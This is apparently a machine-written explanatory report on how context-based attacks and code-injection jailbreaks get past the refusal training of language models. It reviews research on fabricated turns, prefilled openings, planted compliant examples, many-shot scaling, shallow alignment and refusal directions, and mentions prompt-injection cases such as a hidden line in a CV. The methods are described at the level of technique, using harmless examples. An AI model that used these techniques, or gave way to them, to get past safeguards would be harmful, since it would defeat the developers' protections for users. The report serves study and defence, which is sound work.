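# Context-based manipulation and code injection as jailbreaks of aligned language models

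## How a chat model reads a conversation, and what the two attacks are

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce output its safety training taught it to refuse. Many jailbreaks require only the ability to send the model text. Two families of such attacks use abilities that people value in these models. Context-based attacks exploit a model's sensitivity to the conversation it receives. The attacker plants examples, invents earlier turns, or moves slowly from harmless requests to a forbidden one. Code injection exploits the model's programming skill by expressing the forbidden request as a programming task. Both depend on the input a chat model receives, which is rather different from what the chat window suggests.

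### One stream of text

A large language model assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any sequence of tokens it computes

p(next token | context),

a probability for every token that could come next. The context is all the text the model reads before it writes that token. To produce a reply, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again, and so on until a token that marks the end comes up. If x stands for the conversation so far, the probability of a reply with tokens y₁ to yₙ is therefore

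p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Every token of the reply becomes part of the context for the tokens after it, so the opening words of an answer can steer the rest.

Chat training doesn't change this process. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who use the company's software library, states that chat models still just "continue a sequence of tokens". A chat template is a fixed format that turns the dialogue into this sequence. It joins the messages into a single text and labels each with role tags, which mark who is speaking.

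Suppose a user writes "Hi there!", the assistant answers "Nice to meet you!", and the user then asks "Can I ask a question?" The application stores three messages, each labeled with a role. The template joins them into one string, placing a marker before each message to open that role's turn and another after it to close the turn. It ends the string with a marker that opens a new assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that if the developer leaves out this last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

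The common roles are system (the developer's directions, usually at the start), user and assistant, and many templates have further tags for a model's reasoning or for the output of tools. The markers are a convention that each model learns in training. Two chat models in the Hugging Face guide, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, descend from the same base model but use different markers, and both would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. A parser for a strict data format applies the format's rules mechanically, but *Context Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model processes structured input just as it processes loose prose. The tags influence the model's predictions but don't strictly constrain them.

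The model itself also carries nothing over from one turn to the next. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the application resends the earlier messages, including the model's answers, with the new message at the end. If a user asks for a joke and then asks why it is funny, the second request has to contain the joke. OpenAI can also store the history on its servers, so that the developer sends only an identifier, but the earlier tokens still count and are billed as input. The input, the reply and any reasoning tokens must together fit into the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens for a single request.

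Wei and colleagues conclude that the model essentially starts over with each user message. It has no separate memory of its earlier replies, only a text that attributes certain words to it. An attacker who can alter that text can therefore insert a fabricated user or model turn, and the model has nothing to check it against.

### Where refusals come from

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which yields a base model. Developers then fine-tune the base model on conversations so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Yi, Liu and colleagues note in their 2024 survey, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, that pretraining text inevitably contains harmful material. Developers therefore usually add safety training before release. An aligned model has been further trained to be helpful and to refuse certain requests,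 and the part of this training that teaches it to refuse is called refusal training.

Yi and colleagues describe two main ways of aligning a model: fine-tuning it on examples of safe behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. Both methods adjust the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its probabilities. Afterwards, the likely continuation of a harmful request is the opening of a refusal. Wei and colleagues observed in 2024 that ChatGPT answered various harmful requests with the same short apology.

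A refusal is therefore a continuation like any other. The model has no separate rule that checks whether a topic is forbidden, though some products add filters around it, so anything that shifts the probabilities can also shift the refusal. The same weights are also trained for other aims, such as following instructions. When these aims conflict with refusing, a situation researchers call competing objectives, the model does not always refuse.

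Examples in the context greatly shift a model's probabilities for what comes next. If a prompt lists three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the most likely continuation is the French for the fourth. This is called in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task or pattern from examples in the context, with no change to its weights. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, from HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, contrasts the technique with fine-tuning, which does change the weights and can require a large and costly set of labelled examples. In-context learning lets ordinary users adapt a model to a task by typing. The developer sets the weights through refusal training before release, but anyone who can write into the context also has some influence on what the model does, for as long as the text stays there.

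### The two attacks among other jailbreaks

Yi and colleagues sort jailbreaks first by how much of the target model the attacker can see. White-box attacks need access to the model's internals, or at least its output token probabilities, while black-box attacks need only the ability to send text and read the reply.

| Access | Class in the survey by Yi and colleagues | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
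| White-box | Gradient-based | Searches for a prompt with the help of the model's gradients, which show how small changes of input affect the output |
| White-box | Logits-based | Works from the probabilities of the output tokens |
| White-box | Fine-tuning-based | Retrains the model on harmful examples |
| Black-box | Template completion | Places the harmful question inside a template that supplies a misleading setting |
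| Black-box | Prompt rewriting | Puts the request into a cipher or a language that safety training covers thinly |
| Black-box | LLM-based generation | Has another language model write or improve the prompts |

The survey divides template completion into three branches. In scenario nesting, the attacker wraps the request in a deceptive situation, such as a story within a story, where helping seems to be part of the plot. Context-based attacks put adversarial examples into the context, so that a pattern is already in place when the model reads the forbidden request. Code injection relies on the model's understanding of programming.

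This report covers context-based attacks and code injection. It discusses scenario nesting and the other classes only where an experiment combines them with one of these two. It uses "context-based attack" somewhat more broadly than the survey by Yi and colleagues, which builds the category mainly around planted examples but also includes multi-step prompts and poisoned documents that a model retrieves. Here the term also includes fabricated turns and escalation, in which several real turns move from harmless requests towards a forbidden one. All of these exploit the model's dependence on earlier text in its context.

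The survey's classes overlap. It lists ReNeLLM under scenario nesting, although one of that attack's three scenarios is a code-completion task. It lists CodeChameleon under code injection, although that attack encrypts the request and the survey puts ciphers under prompt rewriting. Splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble counts as a kind of cipher in one passage and as code injection in another. The taxonomy is best read as a list of techniques that attackers combine, so the success rate of a "code" attack may partly reflect encryption or a cover story.

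The term "code injection" has an older meaning in computer security. In the classical attack, a hostile string reaches a program that runs it. In SQL injection, the best-known case, an attacker sends text through a web form to a database engine, which executes part of it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that parameterised queries properly fix this problem because they ensure the engine can never interpret the input as an instruction.

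The jailbreak named after code injection does not require any program to run. Yi and colleagues give a harmless example, which they credit to Kang and co-workers. The prompt sets a variable b to "Write a Twitter thread" and a variable a to "on inflation", then tells the model to write down b + a and answer the result. Neither string is a complete request, so the request for a thread on inflation appears only once the model has worked out what the variables hold and in which order to join them. Yi and colleagues describe the model as "executing" code in such attacks, but the term is loose, because the model only has to read the snippet and predict a sensible continuation. A real interpreter would return a string with no space between "thread" and "on". A tool for running programs would not help the attack, which relies on the same skill that lets a model explain a few lines of Python to a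 beginner.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Research on jailbreaks overlaps with research on prompt injection, an attack in which a model obeys text from a less trusted source as if it came from a more trusted one. Researchers often test the two together. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025), for example, discusses a study that attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Willison, a software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, argued in March 2024 that people should distinguish the two. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety features of the model itself. Prompt injection, by his definition, attacks an application and requires that the application combine trusted text, such as the developer's instructions, with untrusted text in a single prompt.

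Joining text from different sources into one prompt can go wrong even without an attacker. Willison describes a system that answered questions by searching his software's documentation and pasting the passages it found into the prompt. When somebody asked about the meaning of life, the search found a sample command in the release notes that told a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil, and the system answered as a gerbil. David C describes a deliberate version, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. The recruiter never sees the line, and the system has no built-in boundary between the CV and the recruiter's question about it, since there is "only ever 'next token'".

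As the CV example shows, the most useful test is to ask who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, it is the user, who wants something the developer has trained the model to withhold. In prompt injection, it is typically a third party, and the user is often the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the term as involving an attacker who is neither the user nor the AI. Because of this difference, a filter trained on known jailbreaks may miss a prompt injection. Willison gives the example of an email that asks an assistant to forward the latest sales figures, which would be a proper request if it came from the assistant's owner.

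Sources use these terms differently, however. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Some attacks also fit both descriptions. Some products put part of their safety rules in the system message, and a user who persuades the model to ignore those rules has jailbroken it through prompt injection, with no third party involved. A third party's document can also contain a jailbreak that affects a user who did not ask for one. From here on, the attacker in a "jailbreak" is the user unless the text names someone else.

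### What the attacker controls

What an attacker can do depends on which parts of the stream they can write. Everyone controls the current message, which is enough for code injection, for pasting planted examples into one long message, and for escalation over several messages in a row.

Fewer attackers can control the history. Wei and colleagues distinguish users of a chat website, who can fill in only the current message, from users of an application programming interface (API), the channel through which software sends requests to a model. An API user can often submit the whole history, including assistant messages that the model never wrote. A website user can only imitate an earlier exchange inside the current message. This works only if the model identifies the author of a text by how it sounds rather than by its role tag, a failing that researchers call role confusion.

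Some systems also let the user write the start of the model's reply. Hugging Face documents a legitimate use for this, in which a developer who wants structured data writes the first few characters of the answer in that format and the model continues from there. In the product given earlier, the developer has fixed y₁ and the next few tokens, and the model computes only the remaining factors. If refusals mostly begin in the first words of a reply, an attacker who can write those words has considerable influence over whether the model refuses. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can do this, while the provider of a hosted model decides whether to allow it.

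The remaining way for text to enter the context is through documents, web pages and program code that a user uploads or the model opens during a task. An attack in one of these files is a jailbreak if the user wrote the file and a prompt injection if the file came from an outsider.

Experiments usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a judge rules that the attack worked. This rate can depend almost as much on the judge as on the attack.

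## Why refusal training leaves gaps

Refusal training makes a model likely to refuse harmful requests, but its effect does not extend to every kind of input or every part of a reply. Researchers first studied these gaps by varying prompts and counting refusals. More recently, they have measured what changes inside open-weight models when a jailbreak succeeds.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

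*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Researchers still build on this explanation. To illustrate both weaknesses with a harmless example, suppose a developer trains a model to decline any request to reveal how a film ends.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to refuse. For example, a user might ask a model trained to refuse spoilers for a story's ending, and add that the answer must open with "Of course! In the final scene,". The added instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalises the model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the reply starts with those words, a refusal is a very unlikely continuation because pretraining text rarely continues that way. Training in text prediction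 and instruction following now both make the spoiler more likely, and only refusal training counteracts them.

Mismatched generalisation means that a model can handle kinds of input that its refusal training does not cover. Suppose the refusal training consisted entirely of questions in ordinary prose, and a user asks the model to complete a half-written Python program with an empty variable called film_ending. The model can fill in the value because it learned Python in pretraining, from a far larger and more varied body of text, but nothing has taught it to decline a request in this form.

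Competing objectives naturally explains context-based attacks, which build up a text whose likely continuation is an answer. Mismatched generalisation fits code injection, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt use it to explain attacks that split a request into fragments, as in the earlier example about inflation. However, the two explanations can apply to the same attack. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) attributes attacks over several turns to both weaknesses, because following the user from turn to turn competes with refusing and safety training had included few such dialogues. A request to complete a program is also an instruction, so code injection may benefit from competing objectives too.

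To test their account, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tried 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all released in 2023. They used 32 harmful prompts adapted from the developers' own safety testing and labelled the replies by hand. The most informative trials changed a single detail. Telling GPT-4 to begin with an enthusiastic opening worked on 22% of the prompts, compared with 6% when the required opening was "Hello!" Rules that forbade common refusal phrases worked on 25%, while the opposite rules worked on none.

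The test of mismatched generalisation used requests written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as ordinary characters. The attack worked on 34% of the prompts with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 91% of them and was apparently safe only because it could not read the encoding.

These percentages come from only 32 prompts, so 22% is seven prompts and 6% is two. Claude v1.3 resisted both openings completely, so the comparison supports the hypothesis for GPT-4 but gives no evidence about Claude. Without access to either model's weights or training data, the researchers could claim only "indirect confirmation".

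They also argued that larger models would not close the gaps. The conflict between aims comes from the training objective, which in a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback includes a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Each new ability also creates a new kind of input that refusal training has to cover. The models in the study are now outdated, but the framework is still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for instance, starts from mismatched generalisation and proposes that attacks a model resists individually may succeed when combined, because the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training.

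### Shallow alignment

Open models allow a more direct test because researchers can compare an aligned model with its base model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the reply. They call this shallow safety alignment.

On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". This uniformity led Qi and colleagues to test base models, which had no safety training, by starting their replies with the words of a refusal. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions when it wrote freely, but to only 2.1% when its reply began "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model that has only learned to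 continue text will therefore usually continue a refusal once it has been started. Safety training can therefore produce refusals by making these opening words likely, while barely changing how the model continues after them.

To see whether aligned models had in fact taken the shortcut, the researchers compared the two models token by token. They paired each harmful instruction x with a harmful answer y₁, y₂, …, which they had obtained from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position k, both models read the instruction and the answer up to that point, and each assigned a probability to every possible next token v. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

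Dₖ = Σᵥ p_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) × log [ p_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ]

Dₖ is zero if the aligned model and its base model make identical predictions, and it grows as their predictions diverge. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later. So after the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model predicts the next token much as its base model would.

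Qi and colleagues attribute these gaps to the training data. People who write example replies don't naturally write a refusal that starts halfway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores the replies that the model itself produces, so if nearly all of these open with a refusal, it almost never penalizes the later parts of a harmful answer. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can make a harmful reply nearly impossible by pushing the probability of its first token towards zero, even if the later tokens remain likely, but this protection disappears when something other than the model supplies the first token.

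When researchers started Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases. They then trained it further on 256 examples meant to teach it to recover from such openings. In half of the training cases, a harmful request was followed by 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In the other half, the refusal came immediately. They also mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the model's original replies, to preserve its usefulness.

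| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as intended, and the model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The experiment is stronger evidence than the KL measurement alone because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the failures became rarer. However, the attacks that supply the first tokens closely resemble the new training examples, and the suffix attack still worked on nearly one in five instructions. The model also remained vulnerable to retraining on harmful data. None of the attacks used planted examples or code.

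The depth of alignment evidently depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged safety training with standard direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Across three models, the average suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe reply was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. Staged training also made models more resistant to attacks that supply the start of the reply.

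### The tendency towards affirmative replies

If the opening of a reply largely decides whether a model refuses, anything that makes "Sure" more likely than "Sorry" should weaken refusal, even when it has nothing to do with the harmful request. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on open models in *Analyzing the Inherent Response Tendency of LLMs*. For 30,000 everyday instructions, they compared the probability of 20 stock affirmative replies with that of 20 stock refusals. The instructions differed in how strongly they favoured an affirmative reply, although none gave any reason to refuse.

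The researchers then placed harmful requests among harmless instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. The figures below are success rates on 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Request alone | Among random harmless instructions | Among instructions that favour a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 5% | 32% | 73% |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 0% | 20% | 63% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 9% | 46% | 58% |

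The middle column shows that random accompanying text already weakened refusal a good deal, perhaps by distraction, so only the further rise is evidence for the affirmative tendency. That rise is large for the two Baichuan models and modest for ChatGLM2.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Investigating the Security Threat Arising from "Yes-No" Implicit Bias*, a later version of the work, that their score identifies which instructions favour a yes but not which feature of those instructions is responsible. They also found that the larger Baichuan model leaned more towards refusal than the smaller one, which suggests a trend, but two models are too few to establish it.

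### Continuation heads and refusal heads

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked inside LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the conflict between continuing and refusing. They examined attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is predicting the next token. A model of this size has many hundreds of them.

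The experiment compared two prompts that contained the same harmful request and the same short phrase that begins a compliant answer, differing only in word order. In the ordinary prompt, the phrase came at the end of the user's message, and the models typically refused. In the jailbreak prompt, it came just after the marker that closes the user's turn, where the model's own reply begins. The jailbreak's success rate against LLaMA-2 reached 16%, 26% and 58% on three sets of harmful requests. Qwen2.5 was more vulnerable, with rates of 36% and 68% on the two sets for which the study gives its scores.

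Deng and colleagues first looked for heads that carried the difference between the prompts. They used path patching, which copies one head's output from one run of the model into another and measures how the predictions change. The published formula doesn't match the direction of copying they describe, because as written it would give the highest score to a head with no effect. This may be a slip in the write-up, but it means the argument depends on the later tests.

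In those tests, the researchers set the output of selected heads to zero and repeated the attack. They called a head a safety head if the attack then succeeded more often, and a continuation head if it succeeded less often. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2 with three heads of each kind switched off.

| Set of harmful requests | No change | Safety heads off | Continuation heads off | Random heads off |
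|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 34.0% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 38.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 58.0% |

Amplifying the heads had the opposite effects. Amplifying three continuation heads raised attack success on MaliciousInstruct to 92%, while amplifying three safety heads lowered it to 16%.

An intervention of this kind can show that a head's output makes a difference in a given model on a given set of prompts, which a correlation could not, and the comparison with random heads rules out the objection that any disturbance would do the same. It does not establish that the head's function is to refuse or continue. Deng and colleagues assigned the labels by the effect on attack success, so a label such as "safety head" summarizes that effect without independently explaining it. Zeroing or strongly amplifying a head also puts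 the model into a state that it may never reach by itself. The effects are also partial, since the attack still worked on 44% of MaliciousInstruct with the three continuation heads off.

The label "safety heads" fits loosely, since these heads seem to have different functions in different models. Deng and colleagues asked each model to answer yes or no to whether a request was harmful. Switching off LLaMA-2's safety heads cut the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%, so these heads seem to help it recognise harm. Switching off Qwen2.5's safety heads left its share at 97.1%, while strongly amplifying them reduced it to 44.6%. The researchers conclude that in Qwen2.5 these heads drive refusal itself, which would make the model more likely to answer "no" even when that is wrong.

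The study also limited replies to 32 tokens because the researchers reasoned that a model shows early whether it will refuse or continue. A reply that began to comply and then refused would therefore count as a successful attack. The researchers tested only two models of about seven billion parameters and one kind of attack, and they leave open whether the same competition underlies attacks over several turns.

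### The refusal direction

Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each token and passes from layer to layer. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for a set of harmful instructions and subtracted the average for a set of harmless ones. The difference is a direction in that space, called the refusal direction.

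"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tests whether one direction in a model's activations controls refusal, using 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing each activation's component along this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, one model was asked for three health benefits of yoga and replied that such information could be dangerous.

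Arditi and colleagues also found that a jailbreak can suppress this signal. In a small Qwen model, a meaningless suffix found by automated search reduced the signal along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix. They tested only one suffix on one model, and they add that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal.

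Adjusting a single direction is a convenient way to control refusal, but later work shows that the mechanism has more parts. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven sets of prompts, including unsafe requests, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed clearly, but adding any of them had much the same effect of making the model refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left other kinds of refusal at about 30% to 50%. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites work by Wollschläger and co-workers that found families of directions that can control refusal.

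### Recognising harm without refusing

Whether the direction represents harm or refusal matters for explaining jailbreaks. Better recognition of harm would help against an attack that hides the harm from the model, but if the model recognizes the harm and answers anyway, the failure occurs later in its processing.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared three open models' activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template before the reply begins. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. When the researchers left out the few template tokens after the instruction, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, with smaller drops for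 the other two models.

The researchers found a different direction at each place and tested the two directions separately. They asked the model a harmless question, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, and told it to reply "Certainly" if the question could cause harm and "No" if it could not, so that a judgement of harm would produce the agreeable word. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

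Zhao and colleagues then measured both signals during successful jailbreaks. Suffixes found by search and ready-made attack templates generally lowered the refusal signal, while in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal as well. They did not test planted examples or code injection, so either could work by lowering the refusal signal alone or by lowering both.

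Models also seem to keep recognizing harmful content deep into a reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and read the activations there. These activations separated harmful from harmless replies increasingly clearly as the reply went on, and much better than the activations at the reply's own latest token did. This fits well with shallow alignment, since the model has information that the text is harmful but that information has little influence on the next word.

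### How much "pattern recognition" explains

Describing a language model as a pattern recogniser that the attacker supplies with the wrong pattern explains something when it predicts which change to the text will change the outcome. Several of the experiments meet that standard. Base models with no safety training continued a refusal once someone had begun it. GPT-4 complied more often after an enthusiastic opening than after "Hello!". Moving a phrase across the boundary between two turns changed the result even though the words stayed the same. The number of planted examples offers another test, since more examples should have more effect if the model is continuing a pattern.

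Used more loosely, the phrase only redescribes the failure. Refusing, complying and correctly judging a request to be harmful are all learned patterns, so saying that the model followed the wrong pattern does not explain why it did so. Zhao and colleagues found jailbreaks in which the model still recognised the request as harmful but did not refuse, so one popular version of the explanation, that the model fails to recognise a disguised request as harmful, is wrong in some cases.

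Explanations of code injection are the most at risk of being circular. Researchers can infer from a successful attack that refusal training did not cover code, then cite that missing coverage as the reason the attack succeeded. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so outsiders can't check. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem for shallow alignment by changing the training and measuring the result. The equivalent test for code would add programming tasks to a model's refusal training, then measure whether the model also refuses harmful requests in forms of code absent from the new examples.

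## Planted examples and the learning of compliance

The model trained to refuse film spoilers can also show how planted examples work. A user writes out ten exchanges in which an assistant gives away a film's ending, then asks about an eleventh film. The ten exchanges make another spoiler the likely continuation, even though the user gives the model no reason to answer and doesn't disguise the request.

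### A few examples, for and against refusal

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with harmful requests and called the method the In-Context Attack. They took requests from AdvBench, a benchmark of about 500 harmful instructions, paired each with a compliant answer, and put the pairs before the request they wanted the model to answer. The pairs could be about quite different subjects from the final request, so the same set worked for many requests. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench. A dash means the prompt did not fit in the model's context window.

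| Examples | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

These models are long out of date, but the pattern in their results is still informative. Five examples had little effect on GPT-4 and after fifteen it complied with 79% of requests, so a test that stopped at five would have made it look almost immune.

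The researchers also used planted examples as a defence. In their In-Context Defense, the developer precedes the user's message with one or two exchanges in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. Against suffixes that an automated search had found on other models, one refusal example cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 60% to 12%, and two cut it to 4%. The defence was weaker against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Two examples cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 20% to 2%, but on Vicuna only from 59% to 48%. When the attacker ran the suffix search with the refusal examples already in place, average success on three open models still fell from 65% to 40%.

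Wei, Wang and colleagues then tested the two methods against each other on Vicuna. Two refusal examples reduced the attack's success rate from 8% to 1% when it used one harmful example, but only from 87% to 56% when it used ten. An attacker with room for more harmful examples can therefore overcome a fixed number of refusals.

To explain why so few examples are enough, the researchers treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one harmful and one safe:

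p = λ·p_H + (1 − λ)·p_S

Here p_H and p_S are the probabilities that the harmful and safe sources assign to a reply, and λ is the weight of the harmful source, which safety training makes small. Each harmful example is much likelier to have come from the harmful source, so it multiplies the odds in that source's favour by at least e^Δ, where Δ measures how easily the two sources can be told apart. Under these assumptions, the number of examples k that brings the model's expected harmfulness within ε of the harmful source's is at most about

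k = (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)).

With invented values of Δ = 1, λ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives ten examples. For refusal examples, 1 − λ replaces λ and the result is three. The number is lower because an aligned model already gives more weight to the safe source, which is consistent with the small number of examples that the defence needed. However, the theorem assumes that examples change only the weights of the two sources, not the sources themselves, and nobody has shown that a real model works this way.

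### Hundreds of examples

The three smaller models in that experiment had room for only 10 or 15 examples in their context windows. At the start of 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, but windows grew quickly over the following year. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used the extra room to plant hundreds of examples.

The researchers produced the examples with a model trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. They shuffled the resulting exchanges, joined them into one long dialogue, added the target request and sent everything as a single query. The experiments used models that are now outdated. Most used Claude 2.0, and some also covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

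They ran three kinds of test. The first used harmful requests, such as requests for disinformation. The second used yes-or-no questions from personality tests, where certain answers indicate traits such as psychopathy. The third used harmless questions, and the attack succeeded if the model replied with an insult. On Claude 2.0, the attack on harmful requests failed completely with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. The success rate was still rising at about 70,000 tokens, the length of the longest prompts in that test. On the personality questions, around 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the unwanted answers.

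When the final request concerned deception, examples that all concerned discrimination did not work, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception itself. The model therefore seems to pick up a general pattern of answering whatever it receives, but only if the examples are varied enough. Part of the Anthropic team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with separate code and the public benchmark HarmBench, and the attack succeeded more often than any other jailbreak in the benchmark.

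### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of additional examples followed a simple formula:

−E[log p(harmful reply | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

On the left, p is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply after n planted examples, and E is the average over many target requests. Because of the minus sign, a lower value means a more probable reply. With one example, the value is C + K. The exponent α sets how fast the value falls, with each doubling of n multiplying the first term by 2^(−α). K is a floor that the value never drops below, however many examples the attacker adds.

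With the invented values C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and natural logarithms, the formula gives 4/√16 = 1 at n = 16, so the probability is e^(−1), or about 37%. The table compares this case with a model whose C is twice as large and one whose α is half as large.

| Examples (n) | C = 4, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 4, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.03% | 2% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 14% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 24% |
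| 256 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 88% | 78% | 49% |

Doubling C makes success very unlikely with few examples, but the attacker can reach any earlier probability by using four times as many: 37% takes 64 examples instead of 16, and 78% takes 1,024 instead of 256. In general, doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α). Halving α instead gives much more protection when there are many examples, because the attacker would then need 65,536 to reach 78%. If α were zero, adding examples would have no effect. Raising the floor K to 2 would also help, by keeping the probability below 14% for any number of examples.

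When K is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve becomes a straight line. C determines its height, or intercept, and α determines its slope. Changing the layout or language of the planted dialogue moved the intercept but left the slope much the same.

The formula describes the probability of one particular reply, so it does not directly give an attack success rate. The invented percentages would be realistic for a one-word answer, but the measured values for longer replies ran from about 100 to more than 500, because any single wording of a long answer is improbable even if the model is certain to comply in some form. The measured curves also differ in shape from what the mixture theory predicts. In the theory, every example adds at least a fixed amount to the log-odds of the harmful source, whereas in the measured curves each further example has less effect than the one before.

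Performance on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, also followed power laws. This is some evidence that the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, and Anil and colleagues feared that blocking the attack might damage that learning. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they learned faster from both harmful and useful examples.

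### Why more safety training only delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve while models went through standard alignment, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept, making a harmful reply less likely when there were few examples. (One caption in the paper has the intercept falling, but the text and the reported drop in harmful behaviour both indicate that it rose.) Neither method reduced the exponent, so additional examples kept working at the same rate.

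In the terms of the invented example, training increased C but did not change α. This can protect a model with a short context window, because the attacker runs out of room for examples. The protection shrinks as windows grow, and the longest grew from 4,000 tokens to 10 million in the year to early 2024, an increase of about 2,500 times. With α = 0.5, fitting 2,500 times as many examples cancels a fiftyfold increase in C. Combining planted examples with another jailbreak also lowered the number of examples required, which further weakens the protection.

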